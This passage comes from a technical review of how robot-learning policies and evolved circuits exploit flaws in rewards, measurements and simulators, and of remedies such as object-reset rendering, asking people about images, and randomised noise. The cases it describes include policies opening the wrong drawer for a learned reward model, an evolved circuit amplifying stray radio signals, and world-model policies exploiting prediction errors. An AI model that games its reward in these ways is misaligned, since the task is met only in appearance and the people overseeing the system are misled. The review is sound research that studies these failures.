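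The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so each stack made with the wrong cube replaced one made with the right cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of these two outcomes, not the average score over all attempts. Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from the lower position, whichever cube it was. The team predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the wrong cube was in the lower position, but not if the right cube was.

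When the wrong cube was in the lower position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%. In a third arrangement, the target was back in the upper position, but the second cube was blue in half of the attempts. Robometer distinguished blue from red, and its scores for both colours combined favoured the target's position. The team predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and the rate again fell to zero.

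The same reward model can therefore produce a good policy or a terrible one depending on where two cubes stand. Across nine sets of training runs on the two tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true one. The team made seven of those predictions before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run. However, someone has to think of the wrong-object failure first and label the attempts that show it.

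### Removing the reward for the wrong object

To fix this, Luo and colleagues propose changing the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, a program takes the eight saved moments, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, and renders the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it began, and the robot appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

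Training with these images raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, about the same as training on the true opening. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because successful attempts usually nudge the other drawers slightly.

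Three policies trained with the repaired reward also ran on the real arm. They opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 attempts (10.8%), compared with 29 for the original Robometer policies, a difference of 13.3 ± 10.0 percentage points. They succeeded in 22 attempts, about as often as the original policies. The team ran these trials after the others instead of mixing them in, so a change in the robot or the room could explain part of the difference, though the simulated results make it unlikely that this explains all of it.

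The repair assumes that a robot gets no credit for moving objects the instruction doesn't mention. That works for drawers and cubes, but it could cause problems when the robot has to move a cup to reach the book underneath. The repair also needs a simulator that can restore an earlier moment and change one object. Policies have also learned to exploit success classifiers while training on real robots, where an ordinary camera records only what happened. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the camera can't show the same scene with that drawer closed.

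## What loopholes do robots find when they learn on real hardware?

When a robot learns on physical equipment, any loophole must come from the equipment, the measurement or the goal, not from a simulator. The best-documented cases involve electronic circuits rather than robots, but they are relevant because an evolutionary algorithm scored every candidate circuit by running it on real hardware.

### A circuit that suited one chip

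Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. An evolutionary search controlled a block of 10 by 10 cells by setting 1,800 bits, which determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The input was a tone of either 1 or 10 kilohertz, and the output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

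An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves last 0.1 or 1 millisecond, so many people thought the task was impossible.

To score a circuit, Thompson played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, while an instrument added up the output voltage. If V₁ and V₁₀ are the average readings for the two tones, the score was

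F = ½ · |k₁V₁ − k₁₀V₁₀|

The constants k₁ and k₁₀ correct a flaw in the instrument. A plain wire from input to output is useless for this task. Its voltage is high half the time at either frequency, so the two readings should match, but the constants suggest they differed by about 0.7%. Without the correction, this difference gave a wire a small score, and Thompson found that evolution could not progress beyond wires. Evolution was exploiting a measurement error on real hardware, though the paper describes this in only two sentences.

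With the correction in place, the algorithm tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. An oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed that the final circuit separated the tones perfectly. To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that froze cells' outputs at constant values, one at a time, and undid any change that lowered the score. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of those had no wired path to the output. Those cells probably affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

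The circuit was correspondingly sensitive to its surroundings. Its score fell by about 7% when he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, and it also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range it had evolved in, but its output flickered at 43°C, with a 60-watt bulb beside the chip, and at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening.

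The circuit did the task, so it would be a stretch to call this cheating, but it did exploit a narrow test that covered one corner of one chip. The formula for simulation optimisation bias also describes this case if ξ stands for a chip instead of a simulator. Thompson had optimised on a single chip, so the winner's score overstated how well it would do on chips in general, which can differ even when they come off the same production line.

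As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Existing results suggested that this might work. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance.

### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

A second circuit experiment produced something closer to a cheat. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, from ten transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches. Oscillators usually rely on capacitors for their timing, but none were available here.

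Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore rewarded any output signal, even noise, to get the search started:

F = a + k · (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency in hertz, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency gives steadier circuits a higher score. A circuit with an output below 60 hertz scored only a, so that the 50-hertz mains hum would not count as oscillation. Each measurement consisted of 20 samples over 2 milliseconds.

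Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Over 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, the signals were stable enough to pass for oscillation.

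A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms served as the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close and fell if that person was earthed. This confirmed how sensitive the inputs were. Bird and Layzell don't report switching the computers off, which would have been the most direct test.

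The exploit used real physics, but it worked partly because the sample was too short to reveal that the frequency was unsteady. It also worked because the formula for the goal rewarded a signal at the output without requiring the circuit to generate it.

In retelling the story, Dharna and colleagues describe the radio's score as near-perfect and leave out the ten runs that worked. The original paper says only that the score was high. Runs with the same scoring formula produced both genuine oscillators and radios.

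Other circuits from the same line of work depended on laboratory equipment in ways that nobody had planned:

| What the circuit relied on | How the researchers found out |
|---|---|
| The oscilloscope that measured it, which gave current a path to ground | The circuit stopped when they unplugged the oscilloscope, and worked in a simulation with a resistor in its place |
| A soldering iron on a nearby bench, through tiny disturbances in the power supply | Oscillation stopped when someone disconnected the iron |
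| The order in which the computer set the switches, probably through leftover charge | The circuit failed when they set the same switches in another order |

When the researchers reloaded the circuit from the soldering-iron case, it ran with the iron on or off, provided that they set the switches in the original order. Even in the successful oscillators, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

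Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced the radio, because programmers simulate only the influences they consider relevant. Nobody simulating an oscillator would include the computer on the next desk. Physical equipment therefore has loopholes that a simulator lacks, although it removes those that come from false physics.

These two papers are strong sources because the experimenters wrote them, explain the scoring in full, and report what happened when they changed the conditions. But the papers cannot show how often a robot would do something similar, since a network of bare transistors responds to almost any electrical influence, while a robot's motors and sensors are engineered to ignore most such influences.

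### Gaits that suited one carpet

The same narrowness appeared on a walking robot. In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) evolved gaits on a prototype of Sony's robot dog and then on the first AIBO sold to the public. The evolutionary algorithm ran on the robot's own processor and adjusted numbers that set the robot's posture, the path of its feet and the timing of its legs.

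In each trial, the robot turned to face a coloured strip at the end of a pen, measured the distance to it, walked for seven seconds and measured again. Its score was its speed multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that reflected how straight it had walked. A fall scored zero, and each gait's final score was the average of three trials.

The fastest evolved gait moved the prototype about 10 metres a minute, compared with 6 for the team's best hand-designed gait. But an evolved gait often performed quite differently on another robot of the same model, or on another floor. Hornby and colleagues suspected that the cause was the smooth carpet in the pen, where the robot could move without lifting its feet.

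They tested this on the AIBO by laying six plastic rods across the carpet. Robots that took low steps caught a foot and fell. They ran evolution three times with the rods and three times without, then tested the best gait from each set-up on four surfaces, using three robots. The gait that had evolved among the rods was faster on all four surfaces.

That comparison involves only two gaits, so it gives only a rough idea of the benefit. The explanation is easy to believe, though, because the team saw the steps become higher. Sony later put a gait evolved on the rough surface into the consumer robot.

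Like Thompson's chip, the original gaits met the goal as written, which was to move fast and straight in that pen, but the team had wanted a robot that could walk in anybody's living room. Many engineers would call this overfitting (fitting the training conditions too closely) and keep the word "exploit" for more perverse behavior, but under either name the robot may walk badly in a buyer's home.

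In the AIBO experiments, the distance sensor also misread sometimes, which gave a poor gait too high a score, and the algorithm then bred from that gait. An error of 5 centimetres in one seven-second trial changes the measured speed by 43 centimetres a minute, or by 14 when averaged over three trials. By the end of one run, the top gaits' scores differed mostly by chance.

The team dealt with this by retesting a gait after the algorithm had used it as a parent four times. Retesting works because random errors seldom repeat, unlike a simulator's errors. It would not have helped if a particular gait had always left the robot in a posture that made the sensor give a false reading.

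### The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

One repeatable error comes from a home experiment with a robot vacuum cleaner. In 2018 a hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba. To teach the robot to drive fast without hitting things, the hobbyist rewarded speed and penalised bumper presses. The robot learned to drive backwards instead, because it has no bumpers at the back.

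By reversing, the robot exploits a gap in the measurement, because collisions still happen but no sensor registers them. Repeating the test would give the same wrong result every time. A rear bumper or some other way to detect contact would fix this.

The story is plausible, since reversing is an ordinary movement that any learning algorithm would try within minutes. But it is far weaker evidence than the laboratory cases, because the account is a few sentences on social media, with no data, code or description of how long the robot trained. It is a good illustration, and the experiment would be easy to repeat properly.

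### Success classifiers on real arms

A bumper reports one simple event. To judge whether a robot has draped a cloth or shelved a book, researchers often use a success classifier, a neural network that looks at a camera image and estimates the probability that it shows a finished task. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real seven-jointed arm this way. If the classifier gives image s a probability p(s), the reward is

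r(s) = ln p(s)

Suppose the classifier assigns only a 60% probability of success to an image of a real success, because the lighting is unusual, but 95% to an image in which the arm hides the object. The rewards are −0.51 and −0.05, so the policy gets a higher reward for the false success. The risk is greatest for images unlike any in the classifier's training set, because its output for them can be almost anything.

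Singh and colleagues write that learning algorithms "quickly capitalize on any imperfections in the learned classifier". This claim is the reason for their experiment, not one of its findings. They cite earlier papers for it, including the one that introduced VICE (variational inverse control with events).

The team's remedy is to have the program show a person, at fixed intervals, the image that the classifier has rated most likely to show success since the last question. The person says whether it does, and the answer goes into the classifier's training data. The team also tried the more usual approach of asking about the images where the classifier was least certain, but it did not work well. A policy moves towards high scores, so the errors that matter are false successes, which are among the high-scoring images.

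VICE needs no questions. It treats every image that the policy produces as an example of failure and contrasts these with the user's examples of success. In a simplified version, suppose one kind of image makes up a share e of the user's examples and a share v of the policy's images. With equal numbers of each in training, the best possible classifier gives that kind of image a probability of

p = e / (e + v)

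A trick that never appears among the user's examples has e = 0, so its score falls to zero once the policy starts to use it. But VICE also counts the policy's real successes as failures. If real successes make up half of the user's examples, they score 0.83 when they make up a tenth of the policy's images, but only 0.5 when they make up half. VICE also needs enough examples to cover what success can look like, and with images this had taken thousands. Combining VICE with questions let the team start from 80.

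They compared four versions on three tasks. Each percentage comes from ten attempts by the trained policy.

| Task | Robot time | Questions | Classifier alone | Classifier with questions | VICE alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

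The person labelled fewer than one image in 200, but adding the questions to VICE raised success from 0% to 100% on the mug task and from 60% to 100% on the book task.

Singh and colleagues give no cause for the column of zeros, so it isn't clear that the three real arms exploited their classifiers. In their simulated door-opening task, training with the classifier alone almost always failed, but so did training with a perfectly accurate reward that arrived only on success. Training can therefore fail because the reward offers too little guidance, without any false success. The number of times the person answered "no" would have been good evidence of exploitation, because each "no" exposes an image that the classifier had overrated, but they don't report it.

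They did observe one clear mismatch between reward and goal on the real arm. For comparison, they trained a cloth-draping policy on a simple hand-written reward, the distance between the gripper and its target position. The arm moved the gripper straight to the target and left the cloth undraped. This was a modest exploit, and the team expected something like it. The policy could not see the cloth, so it could not have done better.

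### Training with a person at the controls

HIL-SERL, a system that Sergey Levine's group at Berkeley published in 2024, involves people much more closely. It also uses an image classifier as its reward, but a person watches the arm practise and can take over the controls at any moment. The algorithm learns from these corrections as well as its own attempts. The group reported near-perfect success on delicate assembly tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

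A person who steps in whenever the arm goes wrong also interrupts the attempts from which it might learn to exploit a loophole. High success rates under such close supervision are therefore weak evidence of what the classifier would have rewarded if no one had intervened.

More recent work replaces the person with a general-purpose reward model. The closest this work comes to documenting an exploit is a real arm that learned less well from a version of RoboReward than from Robometer. Liang and colleagues blamed this on RoboReward giving top scores for the wrong task. If they are right, the arm was rewarded for mistakes while it learned on hardware. But a difference in success rates can have many causes, and it doesn't show how often the arm exploited the reward model. The wrong-drawer policies in *CRITICHACK* are much better documented, but they learned their mistake in simulation.

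The evidence that real arms exploit classifiers when they learn on hardware consists of a convincing mechanism and some suggestive failures. None of the cases above is a firm example, which would need the images that the classifier misjudged, a separate record of what really happened, and a rising share of misjudged images during training. An arm that learned on hardware to block its own camera, as OpenAI's simulated claw did, would qualify, as would one that learned to use a faulty touch sensor or a sticky patch on its gripper.

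### Why there are so few reports

Physical robots make far fewer attempts than simulated ones. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise the robot or reset the scene. The longest task in Singh and colleagues' experiments ran for 25,000 steps in four hours. At that pace, the 500 million steps used to train each of the Habitat navigation policies would take about nine years.

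A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a trick turns up by chance in a fraction p of attempts, the probability of meeting it at least once in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a trick that turns up once in 100,000 attempts:

| Search | Attempts | Chance of meeting the trick |
|---|---|---|
| One run of gait evolution on the AIBO | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| Thompson's tone circuit | 250,000 | 92% |
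| Hide-and-seek, up to box surfing | 380 million | Practically certain |

The formula treats attempts as independent, but they aren't. A learning algorithm can approach a trick step by step if each step earns a little more reward, and it can also find a trick once and fail to repeat it. The chance of finding a trick also depends heavily on the task. Driving backwards is one of the few things a robot vacuum cleaner can do, so it can find that trick even in a small number of attempts. The argument explains why rare and elaborate exploits are missing from real robots, but not why easy ones would be.

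Human supervision probably prevents some loopholes. Someone who resets the scene after every attempt will notice a robot that covers its camera, and will move the camera. Safety rules prevent others, such as those that depend on hard contact or overheated motors, the conditions in which equipment is most likely to behave strangely. The AIBO's trial ended when it came within 20 centimetres of a wall, and Kadian and colleagues stopped a run after 40 collisions.

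Dharna and colleagues say that accounts of unexpected behaviour are "seldom formally documented". The older papers offer limited support for this. With both Thompson's wires and the AIBO's undeserved scores, a flawed measurement misled a search on hardware, and each case appears only as a brief remark about method. A laboratory that corrects such a fault in an afternoon has little reason to publish it, and readers could not tell from a paper's title or abstract that the fault had occurred.

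The shortage of reports is weak evidence that real robots seldom find loopholes. If a team watches 1,500 attempts, a trick that occurs in 0.2% of attempts still has about a one in twenty chance of going unseen, even if the team checks every attempt against a better measure of success than the reward. In a search as long as Thompson's, the same trick would occur about 500 times, which is plenty for an algorithm to learn from.

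With a few hours of training, a person nearby and a sensible reward, real robots often learn what their designers wanted. Sony sold one of the evolved gaits, and Singh and colleagues' best method succeeded in all 30 test attempts. Those conditions will not always hold, because automatic judging is meant to replace the person and using more robots allows more attempts. At the AIBO's pace of 60 trials an hour, a hundred robots would match the 250,000 attempts made with Thompson's chip in less than two days.

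## Do simulators learned from data remove the loopholes?

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of a robot to predict what will happen next. It seems to avoid both the slowness of practice on physical robots and the errors that programmers introduce into physics engines. In *RoboBuilder*, an AI agent adjusted a physics engine until it matched filmed runs, but a learned simulator replaces the engine's equations. Nobody writes a rule that lets robots slide along walls, so the network will predict sliding only if its training leads it to. However, it must also make predictions about situations that no recording covers, and a policy can earn rewards in those situations too.

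### How the network replaces the engine

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, describe a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its state at each step consists of 45 numbers, which give the body's motion and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. Fifty times a second, the policy sends each joint a target angle. The network f reads the last 32 states s and commands a, then predicts the next state:

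ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t−31), …, s(t); a(t−31), …, a(t))

The program adds this prediction to the history, drops the oldest state, gets a new command from the policy and runs the network again. After 32 steps, the history contains only predictions. In each round of training, the program simulates 4,096 robots this way for 100 steps, or two seconds, and computes the rewards from the predicted motion.

Because each output becomes an input, errors can grow. Suppose the network makes a new error ε at each step and multiplies the existing error by g. After h steps, the total is

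ε · (gʰ − 1) / (g − 1)

The total never exceeds 20ε if g is 0.95, but it reaches about 2,600ε after 100 steps if g is 1.05. A network that is very accurate one step ahead can therefore be useless for predicting two seconds ahead.

Li and colleagues address this by training the network on eight-step runs of its own predictions. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the system and tested this choice in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Networks trained only on true states had 10% less error one step ahead, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368.

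### Imagined monsters that never fired

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the first well-known example of a policy exploiting a learned simulator, though in a video game rather than on a robot. In a scenario from Doom, monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a policy entirely in this learned simulator.

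In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the policy could make it disappear by moving a certain way. These tricks don't work in the actual game. They were easier to find because the policy had access to the network's internal memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the tricks less reliable by adding randomness to the predictions. They controlled the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. The scores are averages, taken over 100 games for each figure in the last column.

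| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned simulator | Steps survived in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives about 210 steps. The gap in the first row is ordinary modelling error, not extreme exploitation. At that temperature the imagined monsters did not fire, whatever the policy did, so almost any policy would have scored 2,100. The movements that prevented or removed fireballs in the early experiments are better evidence of exploitation, though Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often they worked.

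### Walking robots and the uncertainty penalty

Policies trained in the original Robotic World Model worked well on hardware. Li and colleagues ran them on ANYmal D and on Unitree G1, a humanoid, without further training. The real robot's score for following speed commands was 0.90, the same as for a policy trained in a detailed physics simulator. But the network had first learned from six million steps of simulated motion, so it could have learned the physics engine's errors.

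During training, the policy exploited small errors in the network, so the imagined rewards were at first higher than the "true" ones, which came from a physics simulator. The two converged as the network continued to learn from the policy's new attempts. The policy's overconfidence caused more than 20 failures on average during this stage, which Li and colleagues give as one reason for not training on a physical robot.

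A later version learns from a fixed set of recordings, so new attempts cannot correct it. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, gave the network five output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The heads tend to agree where there are plenty of data and disagree where there are few. The policy's reward becomes

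r̃ = r − λ · u

where r is the ordinary reward, u measures the disagreement and λ sets the size of the penalty. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Behaviour | Imagined reward | Disagreement | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange gait that exploits an error | 1.5 | 1.1 | **1.28** | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| Ordinary gait | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.94 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
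| Standing still | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

The physical robots behaved in much the same way. With λ = 0.2, they had unstable gaits and collided frequently despite high imagined rewards. With λ = 1, they walked steadily, and with λ = 2, they stood still or barely moved. The team's project page at ETH Zurich describes the λ = 0.2 result as the policy exploiting imperfections in the model.

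This is the most direct evidence so far that a policy can exploit a simulator's errors and then fail on a physical robot for that reason. Li and colleagues varied the penalty for relying on uncertain predictions, whereas in the Habitat experiments, sliding and motion errors changed together. The main weakness is that Li and colleagues describe the hardware failures in words and pictures but don't count them.

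They do give figures for another experiment, in which they replaced some of the simulated training data with recordings from a real ANYmal D.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88. About an hour of real data (200,000 steps) helped, but larger shares made the policy worse. Li and colleagues say this is because the real recordings contained too little risky motion, including failures. The total stayed at a million steps, so each extra real step replaced a more varied simulated one. Adding real data without removing simulated data might not have hurt.

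### A recording without a fall

Singh's November 2026 audit shows what can happen when a network's training data contains no failures. Singh tested policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model of ANYmal D, without using hardware. The walking policy that Li and colleagues had released fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model.

The released recording covers 200 seconds of simulated trotting in 10,000 rows, and the robot never falls in it. Singh trained new networks on this recording, then trained a policy inside each of three of them. All three policies fell in all 80 test episodes, but their imagined returns were between 3.8 and 5.1. A policy trained in the network that Li and colleagues had released fell in 10% of episodes, and its imagined return was 2.1.

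The new networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, or about one. Even when Singh gave them the robot's true motion until 0.2 seconds before a fall, they predicted the fall in no more than 12% of cases. In the networks' simulations, the failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data, by Singh's measure, as those of the released walking policy.

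Singh calls this model exploitation, and the high imagined returns and the distance from the data support that interpretation. But some of the failure is probably ordinary error. In a simulator where robots hardly ever fall, a policy gains little from learning balance, even if it never exploits a loophole.

The audit doesn't contradict the hardware results, because Singh's networks learned from about 8,000 steps, 0.13% of the original six million, and the three policies were trained without the uncertainty penalty. With so little data, adding five heads and the penalty did not fix the problem. One policy then stood still, and another fell in every episode.

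### Better prediction, worse walking

Singh next generated six million steps in MuJoCo, including noisy and random motion and runs by earlier policies, many of which had fallen, so the larger data set included the failures that had been missing. The best network trained on it predicted MuJoCo's motion more accurately than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the released walking policy fell in 39% of the episodes simulated by the new network, compared with none in the released network.

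Singh trained policies in a version of this network that had received half as much training. The policies never learned to walk, and during training the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty for disagreement was larger than any reward for walking, so every extra step lowered the score, and the policies learned to end the episode at once. Like flipping the Lego brick, this exploited the stated goal, and the penalty meant to prevent exploitation had caused it. Singh attributes part of the failure to two training mistakes, poorly scaled data and too few updates.

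In the final experiment, Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released network further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the original at one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty training updates could be enough to cause this. Only two copies had lower error at 100 steps, so most of the improvement was in short-range prediction.

The reason is uncertain. One possible cause is that Singh measured prediction error along the movements of a competent robot, whereas a policy in training tries many others. Another is the size of the penalty. In the released network, the heads' disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it greatly understated them. To cover 68% of outcomes, as a well-calibrated estimate should, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. Because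 this factor grows during an episode, a single value of λ cannot correct it.

These results come from one robot and one gait, with two or three policies per copy. Singh had planned mainly to test which measurements predict walking, but those tests were inconclusive. The results show that low prediction error is not enough to ensure good walking, but they don't establish that better prediction causes worse walking.

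### Robot arms trained in imagined video

Learned simulators for robot arms usually predict camera images. The network in *WMPO* (2025) generates the next video frames from recent ones and a short sequence of arm movements. It then uses the frames it generated to predict later ones, so errors build up here too.

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on real WidowX arms. They began with a policy that had learned by copying demonstrations. It practised in a video simulator for up to 40 steps at a time, and GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a physics simulator with replicas of the test scenes.

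| Task on the real arm | Demonstrations only | Then trained in SIMPLER | Then trained in the video simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The large gains on the eggplant tasks mean the policy learned much more than tricks that work only in imagined video. The comparison with SIMPLER is harder to interpret, because the two methods used different rewards and training tasks. Success rates cannot rule out exploitation, because successes and exploits can increase together, as they did in the drawer experiment.

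Sharma and colleagues also trained the policy to copy imagined attempts that a judge had marked as successful. Average success on the real arm barely changed, at 29%. Many of the marked successes may have been false, but copying can also fail to help because it mostly repeats what the policy already does.

Other groups do report false successes. In one example from *WoVR* (2026), the simulator predicts a successful grasp that fails in real execution. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), warns that reinforcement learning is "incentivized to exploit systematic model errors rather than true task progress". The example shows that the error happens, but not how often or whether training made it more common. Measuring exploitation would require running the simulator's predicted successes from before and after training on a real arm, and checking whether a larger share of the later ones fails.

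The share will probably rise. According to *VLAW* (2026), earlier work found that these simulators are too optimistic because most of their training videos show successful demonstrations. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds that they simulate near misses, where a small movement error causes failure, especially poorly. Suppose 30% of a policy's attempts succeed, 20% are near misses and 50% fail clearly. Suppose also that the simulator shows near misses as successes 60% of the time and shows the other attempts correctly. If each simulated success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, the average reward is 0.42 overall and 0.60 for near misses. Because near misses score above average, weak optimisation will make them more common, as it did with the wrong drawer.

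A policy trained in a video simulator can exploit errors in the generated motion or in the judgment of whether the task succeeded. A more accurate judge would not fix the motion errors, because it evaluates only generated images and would accept a grasp that looks perfect but would fail on a physical robot.

*VLAW*, *World-VLA-Loop* and *WMPO* all address this by running the policy, recording its failures as well as its successes, and retraining the simulator on the results. In *VLAW* and *World-VLA-Loop*, some of these runs are on physical robots, so the methods still need some of the slow practice that the simulator was meant to replace. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains another network to estimate how unrealistic each simulated sequence is, and lowers the reward accordingly. That network is also learned from data, so a policy might find unrealistic sequences that it wrongly rates as realistic.

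## Which methods stop a policy from relying on simulator errors, and what do they miss?

Retraining a simulator on a robot's failures corrects the simulator's errors only after a policy has encountered them. An older approach leaves the errors in place but varies them so much that a policy no longer benefits from relying on them.

### Hiding false features behind noise

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator needs to be accurate only about the features that a behaviour uses. He was replying to some researchers who doubted that simulation would ever be practical for complicated robots, because they thought an accurate enough simulator would run too slowly, or take too long to build, to save any time.

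Under Jakobi's method, the designer lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, and models them roughly. Before each trial, the program gives every other feature of the simulator a new random value. It also varies the modelled interactions slightly, so that controllers tolerate errors in the model. A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials.

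The averaging removes the reward for relying on filler. Suppose an honest controller scores h in every trial. Another controller relies on a false feature, and scores H when the feature is present and L when it is absent. If the feature is present in a share q of the trials, relying on it pays only when

qH + (1 − q)L > h

With h = 1, H = 1.5 and L = 0.2, the exploit has the higher average score only if the feature is present in more than 62% of trials. A feature that is always present (q = 1) meets this condition.

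Controllers can also come to rely on the simulator's noise. In earlier experiments, described in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 centimetres across. When the simulator had more noise than the real world, evolution produced controllers that relied on the extra noise and failed badly on the real robot. For example, constant jitter might shake a simulated robot out of a corner. Jakobi therefore recommends changing the noise level between trials, along with everything else.

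In the first test of the full method, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of one corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another. This put a solid wall behind the robot, where a real T-maze has an opening. The simulator therefore gave the sensors facing that wall high readings in some trials, low readings in others and random readings in the rest. The evolutionary run covered 17 months of simulated driving in about four hours. The real robot then succeeded in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

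The second test used a camera robot hanging from an overhead frame. It had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi did not model the lamps. In the simulator, each pixel showing a dark wall had a brightness between 0 and 13, each pixel showing a white shape had 14 or 15, and each pixel showing the floor or ceiling could have any value. The way brightness varied within these ranges changed from trial to trial. The real robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

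Earlier controllers had evolved on the physical equipment. They were about 80% reliable in carefully controlled lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Like Thompson's circuit, which evolved on one corner of one chip, they were suited to the conditions in which they evolved. Comparing them with Jakobi's controllers is not entirely fair, because Jakobi also switched to a different type of neural network after the original type failed to evolve in the noisy simulator.

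The method's weakness is that the designer has to know which features are false. Jakobi calls identifying them the hardest part, since many are subtle side effects of the simulator's code. Habitat's designers considered wall sliding realistic, so they would probably have listed it as reliable. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object that Jakobi gives no general rule for choosing what to vary or by how much, and that the choice is especially hard for walking robots. Too much variation also prevents any good controller from evolving.

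### Domain randomisation and a rule for stopping

Domain randomisation varies the parameters of a physics engine. At the start of each episode, the program draws new masses, friction coefficients, delays and motor strengths from ranges that the designer has set. A policy that works only at one exact friction value will then score poorly on average.

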